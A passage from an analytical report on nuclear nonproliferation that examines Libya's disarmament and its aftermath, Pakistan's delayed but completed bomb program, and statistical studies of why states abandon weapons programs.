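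The third explanation is that Gaddafi traded away a program that was worth little. Some officials told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had got a lot for a weak program. If Gaddafi had agreed, he would hardly have kept paying for it. L-2 parts had been arriving in bulk since December 2002, so the program probably looked closer to success than ever to leaders in Tripoli.

Sanctions gave Libya a lasting reason to settle, the approach of war made settling urgent, and private assurances made it seem safe to comply. The program's failure mattered because it left Gaddafi with nothing that could deter an attack in 2003, and he would have had to wait several years for a deterrent.

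Foreign obstruction only partly explains that position. Libya itself caused most of the delay that left it without a weapon. If the embargo delayed the program by the full five years, then without it, and with all else equal, the enrichment plant might have started in 2001 or 2002. Gaddafi would then have negotiated with a working plant but probably still no bomb. This assumes that Libya could have staffed the plant and that Khan would have sold the better centrifuges sooner, both of which are doubtful.

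Libya gave up its program under the same ruler, after the terms on offer changed, whereas Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all ended theirs under new leaders. Libya's case suggests that outsiders can do more than slow a program and wait for a ruler to go. For twelve years the American aim of removing Gaddafi had given him a reason to keep trying for a bomb, and no deal was possible until Washington dropped that aim.

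### Regret, and what other governments made of it

In December 2004, within a year of giving up the weapons program, Gaddafi complained that other countries would not follow Libya's example if it went unrewarded. He had wanted a security guarantee, help with civilian nuclear power and conventional arms. The officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated and humiliated, and many regretted the decision. They had expected an economic revival that did not come. The United States did lift most of its sanctions, and it restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In a joint letter that June, Britain and Libya each promised not to use force against the other.

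In late 2009 Gaddafi used Libya's remaining nuclear material as leverage. Libya refused to let a Russian plane land to collect 5.2 kilograms of enriched uranium, leaving it in transport casks that might have leaked after three months. Gaddafi was apparently annoyed that New York had not let him pitch his tent outside the United Nations.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi. Britain, the United States and other NATO members bombed his forces, and in October rebels captured and killed him. His son Saif al-Islam had told Braut-Hegghammer years earlier that one of his father's most serious worries about disarming was that Western powers might later support an uprising. The governments that had made the disarmament deal seem hardly to have considered this worry. More than half a dozen people who took part in the White House discussions later told the *New York Times* that nobody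 had debated what other states would learn from the intervention. In his memoir, President Obama recalls a few younger staff members raising the point about Iran.

Iran and North Korea immediately took Libya as a warning against disarming. In March 2011 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, compared Gaddafi to a child whom the West had given a chocolate, and North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression". North Korean state media repeated the argument in 2016, according to the Stimson Center, an American research institute. Bush had kept John Bolton out of the Libyan talks, but in 2018, as President Trump's national security adviser, Bolton proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea. North Korea angrily rejected the comparison.

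These statements are weak evidence that Gaddafi's fate changed anyone's policy. North Korea had tested its first bomb in 2006, and both governments had an interest in justifying what they were already doing. A bomb might have deterred NATO, but it would not have stopped Libyans from rebelling. Iran also agreed in 2015, four years after Khamenei's speech, to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions, but unlike Gaddafi it kept its enrichment plants. This roughly fits Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich's 2013 prediction that governments would still bargain but would keep the option of a weapon. If they were right, Gaddafi's death has made complete disarmament harder to negotiate without ruling out a limited deal.

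The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. When it opened new talks with Tehran in April 2025, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called for a Libyan-style settlement that would dismantle Iran's facilities entirely. Rashed (2025) also presented Libya as a model for Washington in *From Tripoli to Tehran*, an Atlantic Council article. Iran would have had to accept the same terms that Khamenei had mocked Gaddafi for taking.

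## A delayed program that was finished: Pakistan

South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Libya all gave up their programs, so studying only those six would make delay look more effective than it is. Abandonment would appear to follow obstruction every time, whether foreign governments had obstructed twelve programs in total or sixty. To judge whether delay helps, we also need to study a state that finished its weapon even though outsiders delayed it.

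Pakistan is the most useful contrast because it began in much the same position as South Korea. Both arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant in the mid-1970s, and both lost it after American pressure. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) includes a declassified intelligence memorandum from December 1975 that estimated how soon several countries could have a crude nuclear device. The earliest date was 1978 for Pakistan, Taiwan and Argentina, 1979 for South Korea, 1980 for Brazil, and between 1976 and 1978 for South Africa. Of these six countries, only Pakistan has nuclear weapons today, though its estimated date did not set it apart from the others.

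A single contrasting case like Pakistan can show whether something the six had in common was enough to end a program. Finding out how often delay fails would require counting every program.

### How Pakistan lost the French plant

In *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them*, Perkovich (2006) traces the program to a meeting in Multan in January 1972. A month earlier, Pakistan had lost a war with India, and the eastern half of the country had become Bangladesh. The new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, asked his nuclear scientists for a bomb within three years. He had said in 1965 that Pakistanis would "eat grass" if necessary to match an Indian bomb. In Perkovich's view, Bhutto also wanted a weapon under his own control to balance the army's power at home.

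Pakistan had few trained engineers and planned to learn from foreign suppliers. The head of its atomic energy commission later told Perkovich that the plan was to copy the French plant rather than divert plutonium from it. Perkovich suspects that Pakistan would have done whatever it could get away with. Talks with France over the plant began in 1973 and slowed after India's nuclear test in May 1974, when France began insisting on safeguards. Pakistan accepted them in March 1976.

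The United States then offered to sell Pakistan 110 attack aircraft if it dropped the plant, and Canada stopped supplying fuel for Pakistan's power reactor near Karachi. In September 1977 the Carter administration quietly cut off development aid. None of this persuaded Pakistan to cancel the purchase, but France eventually cancelled the sale. Prime Minister Jacques Chirac, the sale's main supporter in France, had left office, which gave President Giscard d'Estaing more freedom to act than he had had over South Korea. Giscard's government proposed changing the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that could not be used in a weapon. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in July 1977, refused, which convinced the French that Pakistan wanted a bomb. Pakistan announced the cancellation in August 1978.

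South Korea's government had decided to drop its own contract, if only because it expected France to back out, but Pakistan's government made no such decision. When American diplomats asked for a private assurance that Pakistan would not build a reprocessing plant itself, the foreign minister, Agha Shahi, answered that the country had an "unfettered right to do what it wishes".

### The second route

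In April 1978 the CIA judged that even a very crude Pakistani device was probably many years away, and that the odds of one would fall sharply if the French deal collapsed. It had overlooked Pakistan's centrifuge program. A. Q. Khan was working for a Dutch engineering firm when he wrote to Bhutto after India's test to offer his help. He returned to Pakistan in January 1976 with stolen blueprints for an enrichment plant, knowing which European companies sold the parts.

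American analysts had considered this possibility in 1974 but thought it "highly unlikely" that a country could build a secret centrifuge plant without giving some sign of it. The signs came only in 1978, when British customs officials noticed suspicious purchases, including inverters, which supply the high-frequency current that centrifuges need. Britain acted too late to stop the sale, and Pakistan soon learned to make inverters itself. The United States, satisfied that the French plant would not be built, resumed aid that October while Pakistan was building the enrichment plant at Kahuta.

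The United States and Britain then began a secret diplomatic campaign to block such purchases, according to cables published by the National Security Archive (2011). By January 1979, American intelligence believed that Pakistan probably had all the critical technology and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" its work. Buyers for the program broke their orders into smaller and smaller components to stay ahead of customs officials. China supplied Pakistan with uranium hexafluoride in return for help with China's own enrichment, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), and Perkovich adds that China also provided a bomb design.

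Pakistan was still late. The 1975 memorandum had put its earliest possible device in 1978, if it got a reprocessing plant, and Perkovich dates its first rudimentary weapon capability to 1987. Outsiders caused at most part of that nine-year gap, because 1978 was only the earliest technically feasible date, Pakistan was short of engineers, and Khan's designs lacked the Dutch solution for centrifuges that vibrated until they crashed. But if outsiders caused even half of the gap, they delayed the program substantially.

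It is less clear how much time the centrifuges saved. In 1978 the CIA thought Pakistan could build a crude reprocessing plant in about five years, which would have been around 1983, the year Kahuta first produced weapons-grade uranium. But the plutonium route would have been riskier, because Pakistan would have had to take spent fuel from a reactor that international inspectors were watching.

### Sanctions that came and went

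In January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, showed Zia satellite photographs of Kahuta. Zia called the charge ridiculous and offered to let American experts visit any site they chose. His foreign ministry withdrew the offer a few weeks later. In April Washington suspended aid under the Symington Amendment, a 1976 law aimed at countries that import enrichment technology without full safeguards.

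Hummel did not expect this to work. He had cabled in March that no pressure would make Pakistan stop, that export controls would only "buy time", and that only a guarantee against India would meet Pakistan's security needs. Two assistant secretaries of state proposed $290 million in military and economic aid as an "audacious buy off", but senior officials rejected the idea, and Congress would probably have rejected it too. India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, would not sign a joint agreement to forgo nuclear weapons. That November the American envoy on nonproliferation found "little enthusiasm" among European allies for a harder line.

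After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington needed Pakistan as a base for the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid. Zia dismissed it as "peanuts" and asked for more money and a guarantee against Indian attack. In 1981 the Reagan administration got Congress to waive the Symington Amendment for Pakistan. Through the 1980s Pakistan received about $600 million a year in American aid, according to the Congressional Research Service.

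American officials kept objecting to the program but were cautious in their threats. *Maintain Impediments*, a conference paper on Carter's policy, finds that by mid-1979 Washington was beginning to treat a nuclear test as the only step that would bring a tough response. In December 1982, Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his promises, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. In September 1984, Reagan wrote to Zia that enrichment above 5 percent would have serious implications for American support. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, notes that the letter did not explicitly threaten to end aid, as the head of the government's arms control agency had wanted.

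In August 1987 an American diplomat told Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, that the Kahuta plant had enriched uranium to more than 90 percent, and Zia laughed it off. A month earlier, American agents had arrested a Pakistani who was trying to buy special steel for centrifuges. US law required an aid cutoff for such smuggling, but Reagan continued the aid on grounds of national security, as the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) recounts. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 also allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. President Bush stopped certifying this in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and aid and arms sales ended (Congressional Research Service, 2001). The heaviest sanctions took effect about three years after Pakistan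 had become able to build a weapon.

### The slowdown of 1989 and the tests of 1998

Pakistan slowed its program once, in 1989. According to Koch, it did so because civilian and military leaders agreed that they already had enough to deter an attack, and possibly because they wanted to reassure the United States. Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter, had become prime minister in December 1988. She told Bhatia, a journalist at the Indian news site Rediff, that Pakistan cut its enrichment level from 93 to 60 percent and agreed to leave its bomb components unassembled. In return, she said, the United States promised $4.6 billion in aid and 60 fighter aircraft.

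This was a small concession. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes most of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade, and Bhutto said openly that Pakistan kept the option of enriching it further. Her account also has weaknesses. She did not remember whether she had ever visited Kahuta, and she placed the "cold tests", which test a bomb without its fissile core, in early 1989. Koch's chronology lists one six years earlier, though Pakistan may have carried out several.

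The restraint lasted about a year. During a crisis with India over Kashmir in 1990, Pakistan probably resumed bomb-grade enrichment and shaped uranium into weapon cores, according to *Benazir and the Bomb* (MacFarquhar, 1999). Pakistan's president dismissed Bhutto that August. She told Bhatia that when she returned to office in 1993, officials said enrichment had fallen to 5 percent in the meantime, but nobody could explain what had happened in 1990.

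India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, then ordered tests, which took place on 28 and 30 May. Benazir Bhutto, by then in opposition, had publicly mocked him for hesitating. Also in 1998, Pakistan opened a reactor at Khushab that could make about 11 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, according to NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Overview*. Pakistan now had a source of plutonium as well as uranium, twenty years after losing the French plant.

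By then the network that Khan had built to get around export controls was selling centrifuge technology. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, report that Khan's laboratory began sending centrifuge designs and parts to North Korea in about 1998, apparently in exchange for missiles. They warn that as countries like these learn to supply one another, controls on the original exporters will matter less. Libya's centrifuges came from the same network, so the failure to stop Pakistan's program also helped other countries pursue theirs.

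### Why the same French decision had different results

Pakistan's main enemy, India, had exploded a nuclear device, whereas South Korea's main enemy, North Korea, would not do so until 2006. Perkovich thinks India's test was decisive, but for reasons of pride as much as safety. He argues that many states live beside stronger nuclear powers without building a bomb, but that Pakistan's elite was obsessed with matching India and no American guarantee would have changed its mind. Taiwan supports his point about other states, since it gave up its program while facing a nuclear-armed China. But Washington never offered Pakistan a firm guarantee against India, even though Hummel recommended one and Zia asked for one, so Perkovich's claim that it would have failed was never tested.

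The United States had less to take away from Pakistan than from South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defense and stood to lose $249 million in credits for a single reactor. Pakistan had no American garrison, and in October 1978 Washington was ready to commit about $77 million in aid. Pakistan could also turn to China and to oil-rich Muslim states, and after 1979 the United States needed Pakistan at least as much as Pakistan needed it.

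American policy toward Pakistan also kept changing. The United States cut aid in 1977, resumed it in 1978, cut it in 1979, restored it on a much larger scale in 1981 and cut it again in 1990. Zia's officials had good reason to think they could wait out each quarrel, and by April 1980 the CIA reported that they believed Washington was "reconciled" to their program. South Korea, by contrast, faced three governments that held roughly the same position for the few months that mattered. Perkovich doubts that steadier American pressure on Pakistan would have been enough, because China was working against it.

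When Pakistan lost its first technical route to a bomb, it already had a second, based on stolen centrifuge plans. The South Koreans who worked on Park's bomb had no such plans and would have had to build a reprocessing plant themselves. Much of this difference was luck, since the Dutch authorities suspected Khan of spying in 1975 and might have stopped him then.

The delay gave new leaders a chance to end Pakistan's program, but they did not. When Zia took power in 1977, the bomb was still years away, as it was in Taiwan when Lee Teng-hui took power in 1988. The CIA at first believed, wrongly, that Zia's government cared less about the bomb than Zulfikar Ali Bhutto's had. Benazir Bhutto had spoken against nuclear weapons before she took office, but MacFarquhar reports that she had to leave the program to the president and the army as a condition of becoming prime minister. She later forced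 her way into decisions about the program but never controlled them. In Brazil, however, Collor was able to take nuclear policy away from the armed forces.

### The seven states together

| State | Strength of outside delay | What ended the program, or did not | Did the motive disappear? | How the government secured the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Strong: lost its only reprocessing plant | Threats to reactor loans and the alliance; poor technical progress; a new ruler who wanted American recognition | No; North Korea became more dangerous, but American troops stayed | NPT inspections; closure of the remaining weapons work in 1981 |
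| Taiwan | Strong and repeated | American pressure backed by an informant, just as a new president took office | No; the threat from China grew | Closed the reactor, wrecked the reprocessing plant and gave up the heavy water |
| Argentina | Moderate, but it prompted secret enrichment | Settlement with Brazil; civilian control; lack of money | Largely | Mutual and IAEA inspections; NPT in 1995 |
| Brazil | Moderate, but it encouraged the parallel program | Settlement with Argentina; a president who took on the military; lack of money | Largely, though the navy still wants its submarine | Mutual and IAEA inspections; NPT in 1998; kept enrichment |
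| South Africa | Too weak to prevent six bombs | End of the war in Angola; de Klerk's wish to end isolation | Yes | Dismantled the bombs and joined the NPT; kept the uranium |
| Libya | Moderate; its own failings mattered more | Sanctions, fear of attack and private assurances | Only for a time | Shipped out the equipment and let inspectors in |
| Pakistan | Substantial in the 1970s, undermined by a second route and Chinese help | Nothing; it slowed in 1989 and tested in 1998 | No; India kept its program and tested again | It did not; the limits of 1989 were easy to reverse |

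Outsiders obstructed all seven programs, so obstruction alone can't explain why six of them ended. A change of leader doesn't explain it either, since Libya stopped without one and Pakistan continued through several. Pakistan also weakens the case that democracy ends weapons programs, because an elected government conducted its 1998 nuclear tests. Losing the motive for a bomb fits South Africa well and Argentina and Brazil fairly well, but South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programs while their enemies remained.

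The comparison leaves one explanation. Each of the six governments that stopped wanted something that opponents of its program could give or withhold, and came to believe that getting it depended on its nuclear policy. South Korea and Taiwan wanted protection, Argentina and Brazil wanted trade and technology, and South Africa and Libya wanted an end to isolation. Pakistan received American aid through most of the 1980s regardless of what it did at Kahuta. It slowed down in 1989, when the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan put that aid at risk, which is some evidence for the explanation. But the explanation is easy to fit to events afterward. Pakistan kept going after losing aid in 1979 and 1990, so we have to add that a government must want the reward more than the bomb, and we can usually tell which it wants more only from what it does.

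Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, argues similarly in the magazine Asterisk that guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions strengthened one another, and that most governments that considered the bomb decided its disadvantages outweighed its benefits. On this view, delay is useful when someone uses the added years to change that balance. In Pakistan's case, Washington gave priority to the war in Afghanistan for most of those years.

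At the illustrative abandonment rate of 5 percent a year, a little under two-thirds of programs would survive nine added years. Many programs would therefore be expected to survive the delay even if their governments could have been persuaded to stop. The survival of Pakistan's program does not prove that the country was bound to finish, or that better diplomacy would have succeeded.

Several other explanations rest on a single case. Taiwan is the only case in which an informant's evidence helped close a program, and Argentina and Brazil are the only pair of rivals that contained each other through mutual inspection. Pakistan is the only one of the seven cases in which a stolen design made up for a canceled plant. Libya's failure with Khan's centrifuges suggests that a second route helps only a state that can build what it has stolen or bought.

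## Statistical studies of why programs end

South Korea and Pakistan both lost a French reprocessing plant, but only Pakistan built a bomb. Seven cases are too few to show which outcome is more common after a delay, so political scientists have tried to learn more by studying every known program together. They first have to decide what counts as a program.

### How many states have tried

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans counts only "dedicated" projects, which began with a clear commitment by top leaders to produce a bomb. He finds 17, and 10 of them succeeded. Bleek's count of 31 also includes states that only explored the idea. The share of states that ended up with a bomb is therefore 59 percent on Hymans's list and 32 percent on Bleek's.

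Other counts fall in between or measure something else. *Why did Iran make a nuclear deal now?*, an article on the political science website Good Authority, counts 27 states that have started and stopped nuclear weapons activity since 1945. Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, counts more than thirty states that pursued nuclear weapons and nine that still have them.

| What is counted | Source | States |
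|---|---|---|
| At least explored a program | Bleek | 31 |
| Launched a dedicated project | Hymans | 17 |
| Built a weapon, including South Africa | Hymans | 10 |
| Started and stopped weapons activity | Good Authority | 27 |
| Still have weapons | Petrovics | 9 |

A study's choice of which programs to list affects how it treats the six states in this report. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews of Hymans's book on the subject, lists Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria as the dedicated projects that failed. It includes Brazil, although there is little evidence that the Brazilian government ever decided to build a bomb, and counts South Africa as a success. The list omits Argentina. It also omits Taiwan, where outsiders interfered more persistently than in any of the report's other five states.

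### Estimating a yearly chance

Several of these studies use event-history analysis, the method medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. The analyst lists every year in which a state had an unfinished program and marks the years in which the government gave it up. Five abandonments in 100 program-years give a rate of 5 percent a year, the quantity called *a* in the simple model of delay. The analyst stops counting a program once it produces a bomb. A program still running when the data end counts for the years it has survived, because leaving it out would make programs look shorter-lived than they are.

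The six states and Pakistan can serve as a small example. Their unfinished programs ran for roughly 139 years in total, if we date Brazil's from 1953. Five governments gave up, while South Africa and Pakistan finished their weapons, so the abandonment rate is 3.6 percent a year. If Brazil's program began in 1978, the total falls to 114 years and the rate rises to 4.4 percent. Chance adds far more uncertainty than the choice of date, because with only five abandonments the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent. It is probably toward the low end, since six of the seven states were chosen because their programs ended.

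Analysts often use a Cox model to find out what raises or lowers the rate. Each time a state acts, the model compares it with all the states that could have acted at the same point and did not, and the result is a ratio. A ratio of 2 for alliances, for example, would mean that allied states act at twice the yearly rate of otherwise similar states, though it would not show that the alliance was the reason.

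### Threats that work before a program starts

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions deters governments from starting nuclear programs, so sanctions look less effective than they are if we judge them only by what happens after they are imposed. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against new nuclear programs a credible threat. Leaders who depended on American trade or protection could anticipate the sanctions and decide not to start a program. Those who went ahead mostly had little to lose, so the United States ended up imposing sanctions on the governments least likely to give in.

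Studies that count only the sanctions governments imposed can understate how well sanctions work, a problem statisticians call a selection effect. Suppose ten governments are considering a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters nine. The tenth builds one despite the sanctions. Such a study would find that sanctions failed every time, although the policy stopped nine programs out of ten.

Miller tested the argument using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The results support it. Since the late 1970s, sanctions have been ineffective at halting programs already under way but have discouraged dependent states from starting new ones.

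Miller's evidence for deterrence is indirect, because a program that was never started leaves no record. Miller has to infer deterrence from the fact that dependent states became less likely to start programs once the threat was credible, but in the same years more states joined the NPT and suppliers began to coordinate their export rules. Taiwan also fits the argument poorly. It depended heavily on the United States but resumed secret work in the 1980s despite Washington's warnings, perhaps because its leaders believed the threat but expected not to be caught.

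If Miller is right, the programs that outsiders have obstructed since the late 1970s belonged to unusually stubborn governments. Delay would then be more useful against an average government than the record suggests.

### Rewards, sanctions and force

Mehta (2020), in *Delaying Doomsday*, examines what persuades governments to stop nuclear weapons programs they have already started. The study covers every state that engaged in nuclear weapons activity, year by year, and records the political, military and economic rewards that outsiders offered and the economic and military punishments they used or threatened. Mehta finds that governments are most likely to stop when they face both rewards and punishments. The rewards should let a leader give up the program without humiliation, the sanctions should make it expensive to continue, and the possibility of force should back the negotiations.

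Libya fits this description closely. Pakistan in the 1980s fits it in reverse, since Washington paid the reward and waived the punishment.

A *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* points out that Mehta records sanctions only as present or absent, so freezing a few officials' bank accounts counts the same as cutting off a whole industry. The reviewer also notes that fear of attack is one reason states want nuclear weapons, so the threat meant to end a program may have helped start it.

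Two further problems affect any study of this kind. First, foreign governments probably make their best offers to leaders who already seem ready to accept, which makes the offers look more persuasive than they are. Second, an ending may not last. Mehta treats Iran's 2015 agreement as a decision to renounce its nuclear ambitions, but in 2025 the United States bombed Iran over its nuclear program.

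Petrovics compares ten policies separately, using data from 1945 to 2012. The study measures whether a state expanded or reduced its enrichment and reprocessing plants in the year after it faced each policy. Plants expanded in about 15 percent of the years studied and shrank in about 8 percent. A logit model estimates how much each policy multiplies the odds of either change, holding the other policies constant. The odds of a rare event are close to its probability.

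| Policy a state faced | Odds of expansion multiplied by | Odds of reduction multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Military dispute | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Explicit military threat | 2.2, but very uncertain | No clear effect |
| Nuclear sanctions | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Reduced diplomatic ties | 0.7, weak evidence | No clear effect |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | No clear effect | 1.8 |
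| Foreign aid | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Petrovics concludes that coercion carries the greatest risk of making matters worse and that lasting cooperation is the most promising approach. The estimates support the first conclusion better than the second. Military disputes are associated with more expansion, but they also have the strongest association with reduction, ahead of cooperation agreements. Physical damage may explain some of that association, since a bombed plant counts as a reduction even if the government plans to rebuild it. The estimate for explicit threats is based on only 26 country-years, with an expansion in six of them.

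The effects are also modest. Petrovics calculates that a package of cooperative offers would have raised the odds of a reduction in Iran in 2005 by more than 40 percent. If the yearly chance started at the average of 8 percent, it would rise to about 11 percent.

The biggest difficulty is that the study measures reductions in nuclear plants, which are not the same as abandoning a weapons program, and its data include states that already had the bomb. The appendix lists 103 years in which some state cut back its plants. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China account for 58 of them, and none of the five has given up its weapons. The study's measure would capture South Africa's closing of the Y Plant but not its decision to dismantle its bombs. We can therefore learn something from the results about how states with nuclear plants respond to pressure, but much less about what makes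 a government renounce the bomb.

### New leaders, officers and scientists

Good Authority reports that 14 of the 27 states that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons had changed leaders less than a year before they began the negotiations that ended their programs. The article suggests that a new leader can take credit for the aid and recognition that a deal brings. The Belfer Center seminar *Same as the Old Boss?* similarly reported that new leaders are likely to abandon programs their predecessors began.

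Fourteen of 27 is more than we would expect by chance. If countries changed leaders every eight years on average, we would expect three or four of the 27 to have a leader that new, or about seven if they changed every four years. The overlap is weaker evidence in a country like Italy, one of the 14, where postwar governments rarely lasted long and there had nearly always been a recent change. A crisis can also bring down a leader and end a program without the change of leader causing the program to end. Argentina's military rulers, for example, lost power amid a lost war and heavy debt, which both weakened the case for an expensive nuclear program.

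This is the statistical finding that comes closest to supporting delay, since a postponed bomb may still be unfinished when the next leader takes over. But the count does not show how many of the 14 would have faced a finished bomb without outside interference.

Koch used Cox models to study two earlier decisions, whether to start a program and when to speed it up. The first model covers every country from 1939. Having a nuclear-armed rival and having previous experience with reactors had the greatest effects on the decision to start. In the second model, which covers all known programs, foreign threats mattered much less than domestic institutions. Governments were less likely to accelerate when the military had more control, and more likely to when their nuclear agencies were more independent.

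These results concern acceleration, so they are only indirect evidence about abandonment. They also depend on estimates of when leaders made decisions they tried to hide. For instance, Koch dates one Pakistani acceleration to 2007, but American newspapers did not report signs of it until 2009. The dating error could be larger for older and better-hidden programs, and some decisions may never have been discovered.

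Weak domestic support complicates the study of delay because it can both slow a program and make it easier to cancel. If a country's generals would rather have tanks than a bomb, the program will probably move slowly, and the generals will not object when someone proposes to cancel it. An analyst who did not know about the generals' preference might conclude that the slowness ended the program.

### Why capable states both build and stop

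Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, use a multistate model, which follows countries through several stages rather than to a single event. It separately estimates the chances that a country will move from having no program to pursuing one, from pursuit to a weapon, and from pursuit back to no program. This suits the subject better than a count of successes and failures, because the same feature can make a country more likely both to get a weapon and to give up its program.

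Latency raises both the chance that a state will acquire a bomb and the chance that it will give up its program. One explanation for the second effect is that a state with latency can easily restart its program.

Another possible explanation is that states with the most advanced nuclear industries also tend to be rich, trade widely and have powerful allies, all of which make a bomb less attractive. Statistical controls can separate these influences only if there are enough poor, isolated states with advanced nuclear industries to compare, and there have been few.

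Their other result, that the nonproliferation regime makes states with programs less likely to end them, may be partly a selection effect of the kind Miller describes. If the treaty discourages hesitant governments from starting programs, those that start anyway will be more determined, and would give up less often even if the treaty had no further effect on them.

Outsiders who block an enrichment plant keep a state's latent capacity low, which should make the state less likely to get a bomb. But if Mattiacci and Jones are right about why capable states stop, blocking the plant could also make the government less willing to give up what it has. Which effect is larger would depend on the program and on how much capacity it had already built.

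### The dispute over supply-side controls

*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) reports that all seven dedicated nuclear weapons projects launched before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since, only three have succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Projects became slower and less successful even as nuclear knowledge spread, which should have made the work easier.

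Hymans gives export controls only a minor role in explaining the slowdown. The NPT's inspections and export rules became a serious obstacle in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began. Lack of money does not explain it either, since the states that failed were on average richer than those that succeeded.

He blames bad management, arguing that nuclear projects need scientists who control their own work and believe in it. Most of the early projects were in states whose institutions kept politicians out of technical decisions, while many of the later ones were under rulers whom nobody could restrain. In Iraq in 1987, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and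 the rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

The reviewers in McAllister and colleagues' roundtable accepted that bad management matters but doubted that Hymans had shown how much. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the United States ran the fastest project, although it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. The Soviet Union, with supposedly harmful institutions, ran the second fastest. Gaurav Kampani noted that Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they still achieved little. Iraq also built missiles and chemical weapons under him, which suggests that its weak industry and shortage of skilled people held back the bomb in particular.

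Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies and do not settle every case, and that a good manager could protect scientists even in Mao's China. He agreed that the index is crude and said the field badly needs better measures. He also defended studying only dedicated projects, because this leaves out states whose leaders had never really committed themselves.

That decision makes the figures sensitive to a few judgments. If the projects with a clear outcome were shuffled at random between the two periods, all seven early ones would be successes only about one time in a hundred. Adding Taiwan and Argentina and dating Brazil's program from 1953 changes the early record to seven successes in ten and the later one to three in eight. The success rate still falls, from 70 to 38 percent, and Hymans says that the general pattern survives other ways of coding the cases. But random shuffling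 would then give the early period at least seven successes nearly one time in five, so the evidence for a real decline is much weaker.

The figures also mix projects that failed technically with projects that governments stopped for other reasons. South Korea's project had hardly had time to fail when Park suspended it after a few years, since even well-run early projects took seven years on average.

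Hymans makes a stronger case against treaty controls as a cause of the slowdown in weapons programs than against outside obstruction in general. In the 1970s the formal rules were weak, but American and Canadian diplomats went to suppliers directly. France did not deliver to South Korea or Pakistan, and a German firm dropped its deal with Taiwan. These interventions did not require strong inspections or a long export list. They could account for some of the slowdown that Hymans attributes to management, although they do little to explain Iraq.

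Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, also criticizes supply-side controls, but for a different reason than Hymans. Hymans thinks many states can't build a bomb even when they can buy the parts, while Kemp argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without buying controlled parts or getting foreign help. The design has not changed since the 1960s, and ordinary manufacturing has improved everywhere. Kemp draws on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on declassified American and British studies. According to Nextgov, Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with modest technical and human resources, and that access to technology had stopped being a constraint by the 1980s.

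The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, by contrast, counted only 7 successes among 18 interested states. The counts probably differ because the studies used different standards. The laboratory asked whether a state had produced a significant quantity of enriched uranium, and a state can have working centrifuges long before it has a plant full of them. Brazil's navy, for example, had nine machines in 1985. Controls that no longer stop a country from making its first centrifuge might still slow it down in building thousands.

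Kemp would keep export controls. They still restrict more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and in Libya and Iraq they added to existing weaknesses. But Kemp wants governments to do more to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

Kemp and Hymans can both be right. A state with competent engineers and a government that leaves them alone can get around the controls, as Pakistan did, while a badly run state will struggle with or without them. Controls should cause the most delay in states between those extremes, which can use foreign equipment well but would need years to replace it. South Korea in 1975 was probably one of these states. If Kemp is right about manufacturing, there will be fewer of them over time.

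### The estimate nobody has

None of these studies isolates how much one added year, imposed from outside, changes the chance that a government gives up its program, which is the effect that matters most for the argument about delay. Mehta measures rewards and punishments, Koch measures institutions, and Mattiacci and Jones measure capacity. Hymans measures how long projects took but not how long they would have taken without outside interference.

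Event-history analysis can show whether older programs are more or less likely to end, but not whether delay makes them end, because a program may be old for many reasons. A fifteen-year-old program that an embargo has held up for five years looks the same in the data as one of the same age whose scientists did not come to work. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to estimate when each program would have finished without interference. For South Korea alone, estimates made at the time ranged from 1977 to after 1985.

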